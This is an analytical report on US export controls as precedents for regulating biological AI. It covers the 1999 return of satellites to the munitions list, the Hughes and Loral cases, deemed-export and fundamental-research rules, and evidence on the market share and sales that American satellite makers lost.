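# Satellite Export Controls and Deemed-Export Rules as Precedents for Controlling Biological AI and Data

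## The satellite transfer of 1999 and the rule on deemed exports

Export controls are laws that require a company, laboratory or university to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to another country. The United States has two main systems. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items, and controls their export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items (goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military or weapons uses), under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

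Two parts of the export-control system have long been applied to civilian technology. Commercial communications satellites moved from the munitions list to the dual-use list during the 1990s, and Congress moved them back in 1999, after American satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers work out why their rockets were failing. The deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Both are precedents for controlling biological AI models (those trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to make predictions or designs) and their training data.

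### What changes when an item changes lists

For an exporter, the dual-use list is the looser of the two. Nearly everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR" unless another agency controls it, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that phrase means only that the rules cover an item, and many covered items need no licence. Whether an item needs one depends on its destination, its user and its classification number (ECCN), the code under which the EAR list a controlled item and the reasons for controlling it. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list carry the label EAR99.

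Sales under the munitions list require more paperwork. A satellite maker needs a licence from State for the hardware, and a separate technical assistance agreement before its engineers can discuss with foreigners matters such as how the satellite will fit onto the rocket. For some sales, State must also notify Congress. *China*, a chronology for the Congressional Research Service (Kan, 2003), describes a satellite that AsiaSat, a company based in Hong Kong, ordered from Hughes in September 2000. State notified Congress of the proposed export licence that October, and again the following May of a licence for the technical data and assistance required for the launch, which took place in Florida.

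The Department of Commerce simplified licensing in April 1998 by letting exporters cover a satellite and its fuel, ground equipment and spare parts with a single licence, according to its *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology*. The State Department still controlled satellite and launch technology.

The ITAR also treat help as an export. According to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a "defense service" includes assistance or training that an American gives a foreign person, at home or abroad, in the design, repair or use of a munitions-list item. The EAR mostly do not control services. The main exception is work by Americans that supports missiles or chemical and biological weapons in various countries.

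Under the embargo, munitions-list items cannot be exported to China. A 1990 law that followed the Tiananmen Square crackdown also suspended exports of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, whichever department licensed them. The President could waive the suspension in the national interest, and Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton did so 13 times, for 20 satellite projects.

### Satellites between two departments

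Before 1992, the State Department controlled every satellite as a munition. The United States was the only country that treated communications satellites this way, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. In November 1990, President Bush ordered dual-use items off the munitions list unless removing them would endanger national security. On 23 October 1992, the State Department gave up control of communications satellites with none of nine kinds of sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming or a restartable kick motor (the engine that pushes a satellite into its final orbit), and kept control of the rest. In October 1995, a working group under the State Department recommended a shorter list of sensitive features but no further transfer. The Commerce Department appealed to the National Security Council and to President Clinton, who ordered the transfer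 in March 1996. Commerce took over on 21 October.

At the time, American satellites were flying on Chinese rockets. The Reagan administration had agreed to such launches in 1988, and the first, carrying the Hughes-built Asiasat, succeeded in April 1990. In March 1992 a Long March rocket stalled on the pad with the Hughes-built Optus-B1 aboard. Explosions destroyed two other Hughes satellites, Optus-B2 in December 1992 and Apstar-2 in January 1995, and the Loral-built Intelsat 708 in February 1996. The failures mattered to the Pentagon because China also produces Long March boosters as intercontinental ballistic missiles, so advice that makes the rocket more reliable may do the same for the missile.

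After the Apstar-2 explosion, Hughes investigated the cause from February to August 1995. A Commerce licensing officer cleared its report for release to China without consulting State or the Pentagon, reasoning that the satellite's 1994 Commerce licence already covered everything in the report. The Pentagon saw the documents three years later and disagreed. Its December 1998 assessment, which Kan summarises, found that Hughes had worked closely with the rocket's builders and had shown them how to correct oversimplified mathematical models of the loads on the rocket in flight and on its fairing, the nose section that covers the satellite. The Pentagon considered this a defence service, which put it under State's authority. Hughes denied that it had advanced China's missiles and pointed to Commerce's approval.

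The Intelsat 708 review began after Chinese engineers traced the rocket's failure to a defective solder joint in its guidance unit and insurers wanted confirmation from outside China. Loral formed an Independent Review Committee with members from several satellite companies, including Hughes. The committee met in Palo Alto in April 1996 with four Chinese engineers present, and in Beijing a week later with 22. It generated more than 200 pages of data and analysis, and its report reached China before Loral had consulted the State Department's licensing office. Loral informed the State Department and the Pentagon in May. The company maintained that no significant technology had passed to China. Officials from several agencies who reviewed the matter in 1998 worried most about Chinese exposure to Western methods of diagnosing failures.

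The looser list's share of the blame is less clear than Congress suggested. The Intelsat rocket exploded in February 1996, the committee met in April and May, and Commerce took over in October, so the 1996 transfer cannot explain the Loral review. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mistakenly places the failure shortly after that transfer. The 1992 transfer is a more plausible cause in the Hughes case, because Apstar-2 flew on a Commerce licence and so no Pentagon monitor attended. But the central issue in both cases was help with the rocket, which State had always considered its own to license. Hughes's trouble arose partly because the Pentagon later drew the licensing boundary in a different place from a Commerce licensing officer.

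The affair became a public scandal in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported a criminal investigation of both companies. The next month the House voted 364 to 54 to ban exports of American satellites to China. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 1999 was milder. It returned all commercial communications satellites to the munitions list from 15 March 1999. It also required the President to certify, at least 15 days before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export would not hurt the American launch industry or measurably improve Chinese rockets and missiles. A House select committee under Christopher Cox, which judged that the companies' help had harmed national security, endorsed returning satellite licensing to the State Department.

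No company stood trial. Lockheed Martin settled first, for $13 million in June 2000, over charges related to its 1994 assessment of a Chinese kick motor. Loral settled in January 2002 without admitting or denying the charges, paying a $14 million fine and agreeing to spend at least $6 million on its compliance programme. In December 2002 the State Department charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, with 123 violations. They settled for $32 million in March 2003, including $12 million for past and future spending on compliance, and acknowledged that assistance to a launch operator could aid missile development.

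Satellites then stayed under the ITAR for more than fifteen years. European firms began to sell satellites marketed as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no US parts subject to the ITAR. American makers blamed the rules for a fall in their market share. Congress reversed course in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's control in November 2014.

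The new terms differed from those of 1996. As Hoffner recounts, Congress agreed to the change on condition that the ban on China stayed, and BIS created a new family of classification numbers, 9x515, to implement the change. The ban applies to parts as well as whole satellites. A foreign-made product usually falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations. For listed 9x515 parts bound for China, the threshold is zero. A European satellite containing one such part is therefore subject to American control if its maker wants to send it to China.

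### How a conversation becomes an export

One of State's charges against Hughes concerned Shen Jun, an employee and Chinese national. In July 1996 the company applied for a munitions licence so that he could serve as an interpreter, but it did not tell State that his father was a Chinese general responsible for missiles and satellites. An interpreter hears technical discussions, and export law covers technical information disclosed to foreign nationals as well as goods shipped abroad.

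The deemed-export rule applies that idea inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

The first question is whether any controlled technology is involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item, and it may be a blueprint, a manual or a spoken explanation. A machine is a commodity, so a foreigner does not receive technology merely by working beside a controlled machine. Not every document about a controlled machine counts either,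 because the control generally applies to information "required" for the machine, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that put it on the list.

The recipient must be a foreign person, which for individuals means anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The rule therefore excludes green card holders but can apply to people on student or work visas. Foreign governments and companies not organised under US law are also foreign persons.

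Next there must be a release, meaning that the technology must actually reach the person through inspection or through spoken or written exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened this definition in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A brief look at a piece of equipment is not necessarily a release, because it may reveal nothing about how to build the equipment. Theoretical access to a file is not a release either. If someone steals a password and downloads the file, the thief has caused the release, not the person who stored the file, unless the two conspired.

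The EAR and the ITAR differ on which country a release counts as an export to. Under the EAR, it is the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains to its staff. If an engineer was born a Chinese citizen and later became Canadian, Commerce treats a release to her as an export to Canada. State treats it as an export to both Canada and China, so the arms embargo on China applies. Some universities read the ITAR even more broadly. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* tells researchers that State also considers country of birth, which the regulation's sentence on nationality does not mention.

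Last, the employer asks whether sending that technology to that country would need a licence. If not, sharing it with the employee does not need one either. If so, the employer must apply for a licence to share it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in its guidance page *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, asks for a letter that explains precisely what the foreign employee will do and learn, and for a résumé that covers schooling, every job since graduation and any military service. Applicants usually enter one dollar as the value of the export. BIS's stated policy is to approve the application if its licensing policy would allow the export to the employee's home country, the risk of diversion is acceptable and the employer accepts conditions. The standard licence lasts two years and limits the transfer to the minimum the job needs. The employee must certify in writing that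 he or she will not pass the technology on without first getting any authorization the EAR require.

### Published information and fundamental research

Most university science never gets as far as these questions, because two exclusions take it out of the EAR.

The exclusion for published information is the simpler one. Technology or software is not subject to the EAR if anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers intending to make it public. The government can withdraw the exclusion for things it considers dangerous, as two exceptions show. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to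 make a firearm frame or receiver.

The fundamental research exclusion applies even before results are published. It originates in a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189. The current text covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". A foreign student can take part in such work and see its results without a licence. The EAR similarly excludes what an instructor releases in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory.

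The fundamental research exclusion protects only the results of research, and it has never covered commodities. In 2016 two commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to extend it to physical products of research. BIS refused, saying that the policy behind the exclusion concerns only technology and software. A university that wants to send a listed pathogen to a foreign partner must check whether it needs a licence, even if both laboratories do only fundamental research. Controlled information that someone brings in to carry out the research also stays controlled.

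Publication limits can remove the results themselves from the exclusion. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. But the University of Hawaii warns its researchers that a clause giving the sponsor the right to approve publication generally destroys the exclusion, as does one that bars foreign nationals from the project. It also warns that a private side deal between a professor and a sponsor may do so even when the contract has no such clause. The results qualify again once every restriction has expired or the parties have removed it. A laboratory that decides to keep a finding to itself makes that finding subject to the EAR.

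### A student, an instrument and a manual

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a student visa joins an American laboratory for her doctorate. The laboratory grows bacteria in a fermenter that is on the dual-use list. The laboratory plans to publish all its findings. A company sponsoring the work has supplied a manual under a non-disclosure agreement.

She may run the fermenter. BIS interprets "use" technology as information covering all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so neither operating controlled equipment nor learning to operate it counts as receiving that technology. Researchers typically operate and maintain a machine and perhaps repair it. The laboratory should still check the list entry for its own instrument, because some entries name only one or two of the elements, and information covering just those is then controlled. The laboratory may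 freely share the data she produces with her and everyone else in the group, because they come from fundamental research.

The problem is the manual, which neither exclusion covers because it came from outside and the non-disclosure agreement means nobody intends to publish it. Whether it needs a licence therefore depends on its content. If it explains only how to run the machine, Bureau of Industry and Security guidance suggests that it is probably EAR99, which seldom needs a licence. If a reader could use it to improve the machine's design or build a copy, it is development or production technology, and the university has to find out whether that technology needs a licence for China. A proprietary method for growing a listed pathogen could fall under a separate entry for biological agents if the method is not in the scientific literature.

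A release occurs when she reads the manual or a colleague explains the controlled part to her, but not while the manual sits in a locked drawer. The university can apply for a licence, or it can keep the manual from her and let her do everything else. It cannot safely agree with the sponsor to keep foreigners off the project, because it would then lose the exclusion for the results. If she had become a permanent resident of Canada after leaving China, the question under the EAR would be whether an export to Canada needs a licence.

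Most of these reassurances would no longer hold if the fermenter were an instrument on the munitions list. The University of California tells its researchers that access to ITAR-controlled equipment may need a licence even during fundamental research. Training her to operate the instrument could itself be a defence service, and her Chinese citizenship would still matter even if she had since acquired other passports.

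## Market-share figures for satellite makers

Those who argue that the 1999 transfer did harm usually cite the market share that American satellite makers lost afterward. The Congressional Research Service (2012) stated that the law had limited American manufacturers' sales abroad and encouraged foreign rivals to gain share at their expense. The makers did lose share on all the usual measures, but those measures count different things and give different results for how much share was lost and when.

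### Revenue, orders and launches

The most cited series covers revenue from building satellites. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade body for American satellite companies, has collected the data since 1996. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the space industry for the Pentagon, used this series. American firms earned 63 per cent of world revenue in 1996–98, 52 per cent in 1999–2001 and 42 per cent in 2002–06. Hoffner quotes 41 per cent for 2002–05.

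The revenue series includes satellites for governments as well as companies, and it counts revenue in the year a satellite is launched, not the year it is ordered. Ryan Zelnio, in *The effects of export control on the space industry* (The Space Review, 2006), puts the delay at 20 to 30 months, so a satellite launched in 2000 would have been ordered between mid-1997 and spring 1999.

Order figures avoid that delay. Clayton Mowry reported in his 2000 column *A Strangled Industry* that American firms won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. Geostationary satellites, which include most big television satellites, stay above one point on the equator. Mowry ran the Satellite Industry Association and wanted the law changed, but he conceded that it might be impossible to say exactly how much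 of the fall was due to stricter controls.

Seven months is a short time in a market of 20 to 30 orders a year, and American makers did better in the rest of 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* summarises a study by the association and the research firm Futron, which put the American share for the whole year at 45 per cent. California's makers announced 13 geostationary orders in 2000, down from 16 in 1998, while European makers went from six to 16. Thirteen of 29 is 45 per cent, so these two groups seem to have won nearly all the orders. The American share fell mainly because European orders rose by ten, while American orders fell by only three.

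The Air Force Research Laboratory study also counted launches, using federal records. American firms built 84 per cent of the commercial communications satellites launched in 1994–98 and 65 per cent of those launched in 2002–06. Iridium and Globalstar, two American-built satellite-phone networks, raised the earlier figure considerably because they put dozens of small satellites into low orbit in the late 1990s. Among geostationary satellites alone, the American share fell from 72 to 62 per cent.

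The steepest declines come from the Aerospace Industries Association, whose president, Marion Blakey, testified to Congress in the spring of 2009. Via Satellite's *AIA Pushes For Easing Export Controls On Satellites* (2009) reports a fall in market share for commercial satellites from 73 to 27 per cent. SatNews' *Congress MUST Pay Attention To Safeguarding Sat + Space Tech* (2009), published four weeks later, reports a fall in share of the export market from about 70 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Fragile Industry* gives almost the same numbers for exports of satellite components and launches. None of these figures can be a share of manufacturing revenue, because the American share did not go below 38 per cent in any year up to 2006. They make more sense as shares of exports, which exclude American firms' domestic sales.

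| What the series counts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites, including government ones, by launch year | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Orders for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Mowry |
| The same, full year | – | 45% (2000) | Los Angeles Times |
| Launches of all commercial communications satellites | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
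| Launches of geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Share of the export market | about 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) | SatNews |

### What the loss estimates assume

Any estimate of the sales American makers lost depends on what they would have sold under the old rules. Zelnio based an estimate on individual contracts. After 1999 no Chinese operator chose a satellite that was subject to American export rules, and more than six Chinese orders, which Zelnio valued at $1.5 billion to $3 billion, went to European and Israeli makers. Satellite executives told Zelnio of another three to six contracts outside China that American firms had not bid for because they expected trouble with licences. The two groups total $2.5 billion to $6 billion.

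This assumes that American firms would have won all of those contracts, which is generous, but it leaves out contracts they bid for and lost. Arabsat, for example, gave two satellites to the European firm Astrium in 2003 instead of its traditional supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. The prices also look high. Zelnio's range for a geostationary satellite, $200 million to $500 million, appears to include the cost of launch and insurance, which is not paid to the maker. The Los Angeles Times gave $250 million as the top price of a satellite, and at that price a dozen lost contracts would be worth about $3 billion.

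At least half of Zelnio's total comes from China, where the arms embargo blocked sales. *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law* reports that the Satellite Industry Association's president told a House committee that its members were not seeking to weaken the safeguards against satellite exports to China. Much of the estimate therefore reflects sales lost by keeping satellites out of China, rather than the cost of extra licensing for sales to allies.

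The Aerospace Industries Association estimated a far larger loss, $20.8 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. It put annual job losses at 27,893 in one account and at about 9,000 "direct jobs" in the statement that appears in SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). The statement does not explain the method, but the association may have assumed that American makers would otherwise have kept 63 per cent of world manufacturing revenue. They would then have earned $51.8 billion from 1999 to 2006, $14.3 billion more than the $37.5 billion they actually earned. At the same yearly rate, the shortfall over all eleven years would be just under $20 billion, close to the association's total. If it used this method, the association blamed export controls for the entire decline since the late 1990s, including the decline in satellites that customers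 had ordered before the rules changed.

The estimated loss to American satellite makers depends heavily on the baseline market share. The Air Force Research Laboratory treated the launches of 2002–06 as the result of buying decisions made after the transfer. Satellite makers worldwide earned $50.8 billion in those years, of which American makers earned $21.1 billion. The estimated loss is the baseline share times $50.8 billion, minus $21.1 billion.

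| Baseline share | American revenue at that share, 2002–06 | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (average for 1996–98) | $32.0 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 59% (1996 alone) | $30.0 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 52% (average for 1999–2001) | $26.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 40% (2001 alone) | $20.3 billion | none (a gain of $0.8 billion) |

Although 2001 came two years after the transfer, it can serve as the "before" because satellites are launched years after they are ordered. Hoffner puts the delay at three years or more, which would mean that customers ordered every satellite launched in 2001 before the new rules took effect. With Zelnio's shorter delay, some of those orders would have come after the rules. Customers may also have reacted early, since the scandal broke in April 1998, and slow licensing could have pushed some launches into a later year. The 2001 baseline therefore probably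 leaves out some of the damage, while the 1996–98 baseline includes a good deal of damage that had other causes.

### Hoffner's objections

Hoffner's commentary is the fullest challenge to the conventional account. The yearly revenue figures support its argument about the booking delay. The American share was 63 per cent in 1999, 52 per cent in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2001, then moved between 38 and 47 per cent for the next five years. Nearly all of the fall therefore came too early for the new rules to have caused much of it.

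The collapse in orders is separate from the low revenue of 2001. American firms were still winning most geostationary contracts in 1998, so the low revenue probably reflects the end of the phone constellations or a dip in government work. The American share of orders fell in 2000, the first full year under the State Department, when one would expect the rules to have an effect. The timing still doesn't fit perfectly, because lost orders in 2000 should have depressed revenue in 2002 and 2003, but the American share of revenue rose slightly in 2003.

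Hoffner also blames the telecoms bust, in which Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled its constellation. The bust lowered the American share because American firms had built most of the constellations, so it hurt them more than their competitors. World revenue fell from $12.4 billion in 1998 to $9.5 billion in 2001, while makers outside the United States increased theirs from $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion. The launch counts give a rough idea of how much the constellations matter, since the American share fell by 19 points when they are included and by ten when they are not.

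The bust is a poor explanation for the orders of 2000, because the market for geostationary satellites was growing. Combined American and European orders in the Futron study rose from 22 in 1998 to 29 in 2000. At the time, the State Department cited stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. But some buyers named the export rules. Conny Kullman, who ran the satellite operator Intelsat, said the company was prepared to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because American contractors had trouble giving it basic information. His statement is better evidence than a manufacturer's complaint, since Intelsat had nothing to gain from paying more.

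Hoffner also argues that the Commerce Department had controlled commercial satellites for only about three years since 1976. Many of the satellites in the 1996–98 baseline were ordered while the ITAR still applied. If American makers could earn 63 per cent of world revenue under the ITAR, it is odd to blame the ITAR for their later fall to 41 per cent. Hoffner overstates this a little, because Commerce had controlled the less sensitive satellites since 1992, and some of the satellites in the baseline were ordered under its rules. The 1999 rules also differed in practice from the earlier ITAR regime, because presidents had previously granted waivers for China and that market now closed. Still, American firms had dominated the industry for decades, mostly under the State Department's control, so they could clearly succeed under munitions licensing when they had few competitors.

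Market-share figures cannot distinguish customers who avoid the ITAR from those who prefer to buy from domestic makers. Hoffner argues that Europe and China would have built up their satellite industries anyway, for reasons of security and employment, and asks why Europe did not invest more in the 1980s if the ITAR drove that investment. Zelnio, who thinks the rules did serious damage, also accepts that governments part-own many satellite operators and often tie purchases to foreign policy.

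Hoffner reports that American makers earned 69 per cent of world revenue in 2013, more than before the transfer, while satellites were still under the ITAR. That share was unusually high. The dollar amounts in the Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015) imply an American share of 57 per cent in 2009, 52 or 53 per cent in the next two years, 56 per cent in 2012 and 63 per cent in 2014. Breaking Defense cites a figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies of less than 30 per cent for 2008. If that comes from the same series, the share almost doubled in a single year, which would reflect which satellites happened to be launched more than American competitiveness.

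The bigger problem with the recovery is who was paying. In 2014, 75 per cent of American makers' revenue came from contracts with the US government, which left $2.5 billion from all other customers. When the Pentagon launches several expensive satellites in one year, the American share goes up even if exports do not. (The same caution applies to the fall after 1998, because the earlier figures include government satellites too.)

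Orders for commercial geostationary satellites are again a better guide. American firms won 12 of 19 in 2008, 18 of 39 in 2009, 16 of 28 in 2010, nine of 21 in 2011, 12 of 18 in 2012 and 15 of 23 in 2013. Their share was about two-thirds in the best years and 55 per cent over all six, well above the 45 per cent of 2000 but well below the 75 per cent of the late 1990s. Hoffner is therefore right that American makers recovered while the ITAR rules were still in force, but wrong to suggest that they recovered fully.

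### The "ITAR-free" satellites

Hoffner last challenges the story that reformers told most often, which concerns ITAR-free satellites. An ITAR-free satellite could be sold to a Chinese customer or launched on a cheap Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market one, a version of its Spacebus 4000. According to Zelnio, Alcatel's share of the market rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. Parts makers were affected too. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes a European star tracker, a sensor that helps determine which way a satellite is pointing. Its designers replaced the American components with French ones after the European Space Agency spent a year studying the effects of the ITAR.

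The State Department came to doubt that the satellites were free of American parts. By 2008 Alcatel's space business had become Thales Alenia Space through two mergers. That May the department sent its Paris embassy a cable, *Blue Lantern Post-Shipment End Use Check On Satellite Components* (2008), about Apstar 6, ChinaSat 6B and ChinaSat 9, three supposedly ITAR-free satellites for China. The department had searched its licensing records for "spacebus" and found 56 licences and technical agreements since 1999, for items such as radiation-hardened transistors, sun sensors and propulsion valves. This did not prove that any of the parts had gone to China, because other versions of the Spacebus 4000 could use them lawfully. The department therefore told the embassy to ask Thales Alenia Space for a list of every part in each satellite, with its maker and country of origin.

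For years Thales Alenia Space maintained that the State Department was adding ordinary components to the munitions list to stop it from selling to China, and officials at the European Space Agency agreed. The company gave this as its reason for abandoning the ITAR-free line. But in an August 2013 statement, which SpaceNews printed in full, it said instead that several American suppliers had been misclassifying munitions-list parts as commercial or dual-use since around 2000. The State Department had concluded that the suppliers, not Thales, were responsible for any violations.

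One of the suppliers was Aeroflex, an electronics company in New York State. SpaceNews reported that the State Department accused it of 158 violations and that it settled for $8 million, half of which the department suspended because of what Aeroflex had already spent on corrective measures. Between 2001 and 2003, Aeroflex had sent France 100 chips customised for the Spacebus 4000, and the chips were later launched from China. The department said the chips had harmed national security by giving China "a more reliable satellite capability". Aeroflex had followed Commerce Department guidance in classifying its chips, although only the State Department could decide whether the ITAR covered them. Aeroflex reported nearly all of the violations itself.

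Hoffner concludes that ITAR-free satellites were a weak argument for the 2014 reform, since almost nobody was selling them by then. That seems right for 2014, but American makers may still have lost sales to them in the decade before. Chinese operators had bought satellites from Europe that they could not buy from the United States, and pressure from the State Department, rather than a lack of customers, ended the line. Still, at $250 million each, the three satellites in the cable would be worth $750 million, a small fraction of the $21 billion loss that the Aerospace Industries Association claimed. If the real loss was close to that figure, most of it must have come from customers outside China who were tired of American licensing.

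### Orders after the 2014 reform

If the ITAR had been holding American makers back, their orders should have picked up after the reform took effect in November 2014. The Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2016) covers the first full year after the reform. American firms won 11 of the 17 commercial geostationary orders in 2015, or 65 per cent, up from 57 per cent in 2014 but the same as in 2013, under the old rules. The comparison is fragile because there were so few orders, and losing two of them would have cut the American share to 53 per cent. American makers' share of manufacturing revenue slipped to 60 per cent, but most of the satellites launched in 2015 were ordered before the reform.

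SpaceX complicates comparisons in later years. It builds thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network and launches them on its own rockets, so American output can rise sharply without any sales to foreign operators. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) reports that American industry leads in global market share, but crediting any of that lead to the reform would require figures that exclude SpaceX and count only satellites sold to other companies.

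No econometric study appears to have isolated the effect of either the 1999 transfer or its reversal. Such a study would need records of individual contracts, including who bid, at what price, and whether the buyer wanted to launch from China. It would also need a comparison group of buyers unaffected by the rules, and American customers do not quite qualify. Mowry pointed out that even an American satellite launched on an American rocket for an American customer needed a State Department licence, because European companies provided over 70 per cent of the insurance and their underwriters had to see technical data.

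## What satellite companies told government surveys

American satellite makers lost market share, but market-share data don't show why a particular customer bought elsewhere. The companies that lost the sales may know, and the US government has twice required them to answer questions about it. Together, they reported losing roughly $250 million to $590 million in sales a year to export controls. The Aerospace Industries Association's estimate of $20.8 billion over eleven years averages $1.9 billion a year, at least three times as much.

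### Who answered

The Air Force Research Laboratory led the first survey for the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department's BIS wrote the questionnaire and collected the answers. BIS sent it to 274 companies and business units in February 2007, and 202 of them, or 74 per cent, had answered by late April. A company that refused risked a fine of up to $10,000, and its officers risked up to a year in prison. Firms could give estimates when their records lacked the information. Of the respondents, 40 were prime contractors, which sell finished satellites, launches or satellite services. Another 82 were subcontractors that make major components such as antennas, and 80 were commodity suppliers that make simpler parts and materials such as optics and coatings.

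The second survey was much wider. BIS ran it for the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. Answering was again mandatory, and 3,780 organisations did so between June 2012 and April 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) reports the results on export controls. Many respondents were small firms far down the supply chain, and only 995 had used the export control system for space products between 2009 and 2012. Most of the findings concern those 995.

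### How much they lost

In the 2007 questionnaire, firms reported the sales they had lost each year because of the licensing process. The losses they reported for the ITAR total $2.35 billion for 2003–06, an average of $588 million a year. That is the price of a little over two satellites a year at $250 million each, the top price in 2000.

In the later survey, respondents chose a range of dollar values instead of giving an amount. About 350 of the 995 users reported losing sales to foreign competitors because of the ITAR or the EAR. BIS added up the low ends of the ranges to get $988 million for 2009–12, and the high ends to get about $2 billion.

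*U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive"* (Nelson, 2014), a BIS analyst's presentation of the second survey, gives the respondents' foreign sales for 2009–12, which make the losses easier to judge.

| | 2007 survey (sales in 2003–06) | 2012–13 survey (sales in 2009–12) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported lost sales | $2.35 billion | $0.99–2.0 billion |
| Average per year | $588 million | $247–500 million |
| Respondents' foreign space sales | $13.55 billion | $21.9 billion |
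| Loss as a share of foreign sales | 17% | 4.5–9% |

If the firms in the 2007 survey had won every sale they reported losing, their foreign sales would have been 17 per cent higher. The Air Force Research Laboratory instead divided the losses by the sales that firms credited to approved ITAR licences, which gives a fall from 45 per cent in 2003 to 10 per cent in 2005. The licence figures are doubtful, because firms credited $6.2 billion of sales to ITAR licences in 2005 but reported only $2.7 billion of foreign sales of any kind that year. Some may have entered the full value of multi-year contracts. Foreign sales are a safer denominator, and *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation* (Landry 2010) gives the same totals from data that BIS supplied. As a share of foreign sales, the losses were 19 per cent in 2003, 16 per cent in 2004, 23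 per cent in 2005 and 13 per cent in 2006, with no clear trend.

Even measuring lost sales as a share of foreign sales may understate the effect on makers of spacecraft and components. About three-quarters of the foreign sales in the 2007 survey were services, such as satellite television and leased transmission capacity. Spacecraft and components made up 13 per cent, or about $1.8 billion over the four years. If they accounted for more than about three-quarters of the lost sales, their makers lost more of these sales than they won. The share for 2009–12 is also too low for the firms most affected, because it divides the losses of firms that used the export system by the foreign sales of all respondents.

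Firms reported a smaller total loss in the second survey, even though it covered many more firms and the effects of the rules in general, not just the licensing process. A real improvement is therefore plausible, and would fit the recovery in American satellite orders while the ITAR still applied. But the two surveys differ too much to confirm this, and the second total depends heavily on a few firms. Most firms that reported a loss put it below $2 million. Thirty-four put it above $10 million, including two above $100 million, so these 34 account for at least $520 million, more than half of the lower estimate.

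### How far to trust the loss figures

Companies often have to guess why they lost a contract. In the 2007 survey, export controls made up 58 per cent of the barriers to foreign markets that firms listed. But when asked what made foreign products competitive, firms most often wrote in European protectionism. Some of the contracts that firms blamed on licensing would therefore have gone to a European maker anyway. The totals may also count some contracts twice, since two American companies that bid for the same satellite could each report its full price as a loss.

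The respondents had a reason to guess high. In 2007, 53 per cent of them said some or all of their products should not be under export control. The Aerospace Industries Association and the Satellite Industry Association, which both wanted looser rules, reviewed the questionnaire and the list of recipients before BIS sent it out. BIS also had an interest, because the reform already under way when it published its 2014 report would give it control over exports of most commercial satellites.

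The totals may also be too low. The Air Force Research Laboratory left out "lost market opportunities", the contracts that companies never tried to win. About half of its respondents did not export at all, some of them because of the controls. The later total leaves out firms that had stopped using the export system by 2009. Either survey's total could therefore be too high or too low, and neither survey had a comparison group that could be used to estimate the error.

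Two other answers from 2007 are more informative. Layoffs can be counted without estimating lost sales, and no respondent reported any caused by export controls in 2003–06, while respondents' space workforce grew by 22 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the Aerospace Industries Association's claim of thousands of jobs lost every year, although controls may have prevented hiring without causing layoffs. Firms also reported losing only $671,000 under the EAR in four years. They therefore attributed almost all their losses to the ITAR, even though they had the same reasons to complain about both. Part of the gap arises because many items under the EAR need no licence, but that is one of the main differences between the two systems.

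### Delays and refusals

Respondents reported that the State Department refused only 67 applications in 2003–06, about 1 per cent of the total, and that only a quarter of those refusals concerned Europe, Japan or Canada. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed the lost sales mainly to slow processing.

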